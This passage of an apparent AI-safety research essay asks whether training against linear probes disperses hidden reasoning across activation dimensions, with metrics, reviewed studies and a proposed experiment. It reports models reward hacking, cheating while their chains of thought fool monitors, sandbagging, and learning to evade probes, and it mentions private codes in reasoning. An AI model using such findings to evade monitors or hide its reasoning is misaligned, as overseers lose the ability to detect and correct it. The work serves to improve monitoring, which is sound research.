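*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes a more practical standard, that a probe should have the same structure as the component that uses the information. If a feed-forward network uses the signal, for instance, the probe should be a similar network. Such a probe could in principle extract whatever that component can.

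But such a probe need not be linear. Each unit in a feed-forward network takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and passes it through a non-linear function. In a simple version, the unit outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Four of these units are enough to tell whether two coordinates, a and b, have the same sign, which no linear probe could do in the earlier example of the square. Adding and subtracting their outputs gives |a + b| − |a − b|, which is 2 when the signs match and −2 when they don't. Reading 25 context-specific directions would take about 25 units, and the network in one layer of a large model has thousands.

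The number of layers also matters. Suppose the model splits the signal into 25 pieces of length 1, one per layer, and each layer erases its piece after using it. If the noise in every layer has size 1, a probe on any one layer has an AUROC of 0.76. A probe that combines all 25 layers would reach 0.9998 if the noise were independent between layers. But noise in the residual stream tends to carry over from one layer to the next, so the gain could be smaller.

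The overseer's shortage of labels is a bigger obstacle. The model's later layers learn to read a signal through an enormous amount of training, while an overseer may have only a few hundred labelled examples. The commenter on Byrnes's post suggests using a copy of the model as the probe, because its weights already contain a way to extract the information. But someone would still have to find which part of the computation to read.

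The later layers may also not use the property that the overseer cares about. To choose B, they only need a signal that B is the answer, without any representation of whether that conclusion came from a hint or from knowledge, or whether the text disclosed this. The argument from later layers therefore implies only that the information driving an answer must be readable, not that its hidden origin must be.

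Dispersing a signal across many directions also makes false responses more likely, because signals interfere with each other. Directions in a crowded space aren't exactly perpendicular, so a unit that reads one signal also picks up a little of the others. Suppose 100 other signals of length 5 are active in random directions, along with noise of size 1, and a unit responds when its input exceeds 3.5. In a space with 5,120 dimensions, one unit would respond falsely about 0.2% of the time. If the signal could appear in any of 25 directions, with one unit for each, at least one would respond falsely about 5% of the time. In a space with 768 dimensions, the figures would be 4.5% and 68%.

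So interference could prevent this much dispersal in a narrow model while only hindering it somewhat in a wide one. But the calculation assumes random directions, and training could arrange them to interfere less. Interference would also be a problem for the overseer, because a probe that reads all 25 directions would pick it up too.

### How could dispersal be measured?

To measure dispersal, researchers could estimate the difference between hidden and open reasoning separately in each context, before and after applying pressure. They would also need a control model trained the same way but without the probe penalty, because *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that representations can drift even without that penalty.

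The participation ratio can then count how many directions the differences occupy. Instead of the covariance of all the activations, researchers would use the average of δ꜀δ꜀ᵀ over contexts, where δ꜀ is the difference between the class averages in context c. They shouldn't subtract the overall average of the δ꜀ first, because that would remove the component that all contexts share. If k contexts have differences of equal length and each pair has a cosine similarity of ρ, then

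PR = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ²]

The ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and k if they are perpendicular. With 25 contexts and a similarity of 0.25, it is 10. A pooled linear probe would still have an AUROC of 0.97 in that case, so detection can work even when the ratio is high.

Estimation error can make a simple signal look dispersed. If all 25 contexts had the same shift of length 5 in 5,120 dimensions, estimating it from 100 examples per class in each context would give a ratio of about 13 instead of 1. With 10,000 examples per class, the ratio would be about 1.1. Splitting the examples in half and comparing the estimates from each half would help separate real differences from error.

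A signal that had become non-linear could be even more misleading. If its class averages were equal in every context, the estimated differences would be entirely error, and the ratio would be close to 25. Researchers therefore need to check that the differences are reliably longer than error alone would produce.

Nullspace projection can test whether contexts share directions. Researchers would find the direction in one context, remove it from the activations in every context, and repeat this with the next context. After each removal, they would train a new probe on a context they hadn't used yet. If all contexts share one direction, a single accurate removal should reduce this probe to chance. If they share five, about five removals might be enough. If each context has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, removing the others would not affect the new probe. Scarce labels raise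 the number of removals needed and weak signals lower it, so researchers should use the same number of labels before and after pressure and account for the length of the shift.

The most practical measure is the number of labels needed to retrain a probe. With a shift of length 5 in 5,120 dimensions and noise of size 1, a linear probe needs about 113 examples per class to reach an AUROC of 0.95. If the shift moves to another single direction, a retrained probe still needs about 113 per class. If the shift spreads across 25 perpendicular directions, one for each context, a separate probe for each context would need about 113 per class, or roughly 2,800 per class in total. A single linear probe trained on all the contexts together would not reach 0.95, however many examples it had.

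But a weaker signal also requires more labels. Halving the length of the shift would raise the requirement to about 10,600 labels per class, even along a single direction. Needing more labels therefore suggests dispersal only if the shift within each context has kept its length and the participation ratio has risen.

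## Has training pressure been seen to spread reasoning over more dimensions?

Researchers have measured how ordinary training changes the dimension of a model's activations, and have tested probes on models whose written reasoning was no longer useful to a monitor. Neither kind of study trained a model against a probe. Studies that did so mostly recorded whether the probe failed, and provide little information about how many dimensions the signal occupied afterwards.

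### What ordinary training does

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the effective linear dimension of activations through the training of several open models. They ran 15,000 passages of web text through saved copies of each model and recorded the final-layer activation at the last token of each passage. Their measure, RankMe, uses the share of the variance, pᵢ, along each perpendicular direction:

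RankMe = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Like the participation ratio, RankMe equals k when k directions share the variance equally, but it gives more weight to directions with little variance. If one direction accounts for half the variance and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is about 4 and RankMe is about 63.

During pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, RankMe fell sharply, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again. The models memorised short word sequences during the expansion, and most of their improvement on factual questions came during the final contraction. A toy model went through the same three phases when some classes were more common than others and it had fewer coordinates than classes. Without either condition, its dimension only grew. Representations can therefore expand and contract for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

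After pretraining, the change in RankMe depended on the training method. In Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning and during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. It fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers. Developers use this method to improve reasoning, so at least in this model, ordinary training for reasoning coincided with compression of the representations.

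The reinforcement learning also seems to have made the model's solutions less varied. On a set of competition maths problems, the trained model solved more than its predecessor with 16 attempts per problem, but fewer with 256. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the compression may not have caused the drop in variety.

The web passages were not examples of reasoning, and RankMe is computed from all the variation in the activations, of which hidden reasoning may be a tiny part. The earlier example had a shift of length 5 in 5,120 dimensions with noise of size 1. If half of the responses used hidden reasoning, spreading that shift from one direction to 25 would raise RankMe from about 5,112 to about 5,117, a change too small to notice.

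Models can rely heavily on directions with little variance. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the highest-variance directions instead had little effect.

Effective dimension rose under the other two methods, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. Wehner and Fritz used both methods to train against a toxicity probe. If effective dimension rose after such training, the probe might not be the cause.

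### A change along a few directions

Cai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning through nearly rank-1 changes to the weights, and *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) also reports this. The resulting change in the activations has to be measured separately. In a small 2026 experiment, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic problems from 69% to 84%. The weights changed by only about 0.03%, but when the original and trained models processed the same correct solutions, their activations differed by up to about 25% in the last layer. Random weight changes of the same size changed activations in the deep layers roughly a hundred times less.

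In the early to middle layers, one direction explained 40–50% of the change in the activations, and the top five explained 60–77%. The change was concentrated in a few directions, but the activations themselves may still have had many dimensions. For example, adding the same vector to every activation changes them along one direction without affecting how many dimensions they vary over. A faint signal could also have spread out within the 23–40% of the change that the top five directions didn't explain.

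The same experiment tested whether linear probes could detect reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. The program that checked the answers was deliberately designed to accept a particular wrong answer, which also appeared in the prompt as someone's previous attempt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and copied that number.

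A linear probe on the average activation of each response detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998. But a simple check of whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model wrote anything, the probe's AUROC was 0.565, so it gave almost no advance warning.

The next version of the program also required several lines of working. The model could have faked them, but it did the arithmetic properly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The experiment therefore never produced a disguised hack for a probe to find. It used one small model and a single run of each kind. The result suggests that probes add little where a program can easily check the answer, but it is weak evidence about tasks without such a check.

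### When the text stops informing a monitor

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) examined open models that cheated on two programming tasks while their chains of thought looked harmless to a monitor. The models could have solved the problems honestly in one task, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), but could earn the reward only by cheating in the other, Largest Island. Linear probes on the activations at the reasoning tokens still had high recall after the text had stopped helping the monitor detect cheating.

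High recall means little without a low false-positive rate, but the result fits the earlier finding that activations can reveal influences that the text omits. Cheating also separated the activations during the reasoning from those during the answer, which could happen whether or not the reasoning spread over more dimensions.

Training put pressure on these models' written reasoning but didn't involve the probes, so it didn't directly reward changing the signal that the probes used. The probes' success shows that a model can learn to write misleading text without also hiding the relevant information from a linear probe. It doesn't show that the information would stay readable if the probe's score affected training.

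The probes may also have used clues in the text that the monitor overlooked. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that gave the behaviour away lowered their AUROCs by 8 to 38 points. On model organisms that never put the behaviour into words, the sandbagging probe had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.89 in the tests on unfiltered text.

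### Making the text informative again

Further training can partly reverse the damage to the text. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues started with a Qwen2.5-7B model that often cheated on MBPP, which here means that its code passed the tests it could see but failed others. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught almost none of this. They then rewarded reasoning that was informative about the model's own output:

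reward = [ln P(output | its own reasoning) − ln(average P(output | each sampled reasoning))] / output length

Suppose the model writes two responses to a prompt. The first response's output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other response's reasoning. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the output were equally likely after either response's reasoning, the reward would be 0.

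The reward doesn't involve a monitor, so the model isn't trained to evade a particular one. It could still earn the reward by inventing a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues added a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

| Model | Cheated | Solved properly | Monitor's recall on cheating | False-positive rate |
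|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After, without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of responses to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less, since undetected cheating would still have fallen to about 26% if the monitor's recall had stayed at 1.4%. The monitor's recall recovered only partially, and it still missed more than six in ten of the remaining cases.

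The training may also make activations easier to read. Anwar and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had no induced problem, and used linear probes to predict from partial chains of thought whether the model would go on to respond safely. The probes' balanced accuracy rose from 71.4% to 80.2% on HarmBench, from 74.1% to 77.1% on StrongREJECT and from 68.5% to 73.6% on SORRY-Bench. Text monitors also improved on all three benchmarks. We wouldn't expect the probes to improve if the training had scattered the signal, but accuracy doesn't measure how many directions a signal occupies. The probes may have improved simply because the activations encoded clearer text.

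### Pressure on the probe itself

*RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that models trained against some kinds of probe learned to evade them, while other kinds remained effective. Evading a probe doesn't necessarily mean that a model has spread the information over more dimensions. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models evaded fixed probes while their activations still encoded harmfulness linearly, so a retrained linear probe could in principle have detected it.

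*Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that the model's activations occupied a smaller subspace when it evaded probes. Its normal activations needed 39 principal components to account for the same amount of variance, and its evasive activations needed fewer. This counts against the idea that compactness makes reasoning detectable, because the activations were more compact when the probes failed. But the paper compared two states of the same trained model, and it measured the activations as a whole. The signal the probes were trained to detect could have spread over more dimensions even as the total fell.

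None of these results compares how many dimensions hidden reasoning occupies before and after a model is trained against a probe. Whether such training spreads the reasoning over more dimensions therefore appears to be untested.

### An experiment that could test it

Mirtaheri and Belkin's hints would make a good starting point. The four benchmarks and three types of hint give 12 contexts, and the labels don't depend on a probe. Researchers could train three copies of one model in the same way, except for a penalty:

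- The first copy has no penalty.
- The second has a penalty based on a probe that detects hint-driven answers.
- The third has an equally strong penalty based on a probe for something irrelevant, such as whether a question is about science.

The first copy would show how much ordinary training changes the dimension, and the third would show whether a penalty on any probe has the same effect. Each copy would need several training runs. The task would also have to keep hints useful, because otherwise the second copy might stop following them. That would be a good outcome, but it would leave no hidden reasoning to measure.

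The researchers would calculate the participation ratio of the differences between hint-driven and other answers across the 12 contexts, before and after training. With 1,000 examples per class in each context, a model with 4,096 coordinates, and the same shift and noise as before, a shared direction would give an estimate of about 1.7, which is easy to distinguish from the 12 that perpendicular directions would give. If a hint silently changed one answer in five, collecting the positive cases would take about 5,000 hinted prompts per context, or 60,000 per model.

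The researchers could also split each context's examples in half to correct for estimation error. The directions estimated from two halves of the same context would have a cosine similarity of about 0.6, even though the true direction is the same. If halves from different contexts had a similarity of 0.15, dividing that by 0.6 would give a true similarity of about 0.25.

The effective dimension of all the activations would be a poor measure of how many dimensions the reasoning uses. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained small transformers on sequences for which the ideal predictions are known exactly. For models that saw the full sequences, the activations needed an average of 16 components to explain 95% of the variance, but the ideal internal states needed only 8. The paper recommends isolating the part of the activations that predicts those states before measuring its dimension. *Semantic-Space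 Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses effective rank to measure how varied a model's ideas are, so a rise in effective rank could just mean the model had begun to consider more approaches.

The case for dispersal would be strong if, in the second copy, hints still changed about as many answers as before, the original probe failed, the participation ratio rose well above its value in the other two copies, and new probes trained within single contexts still worked. Repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger penalties would show whether more pressure produced more dispersal.

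The researchers should also record ordinary task accuracy. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* found that evading monitors made a model worse at writing database queries. If spreading out reasoning similarly lowers accuracy, a model might spread it over only a few more directions, because going further would lose more reward than it gained.

Even without a penalty, the data could help show whether compactness across contexts matters. For each hint type, the researchers could calculate the participation ratio across the four benchmarks and train one linear probe on all four together. If compactness matters, the probes should work best for the hint types with the lowest ratios, as long as the shifts are about equally long.
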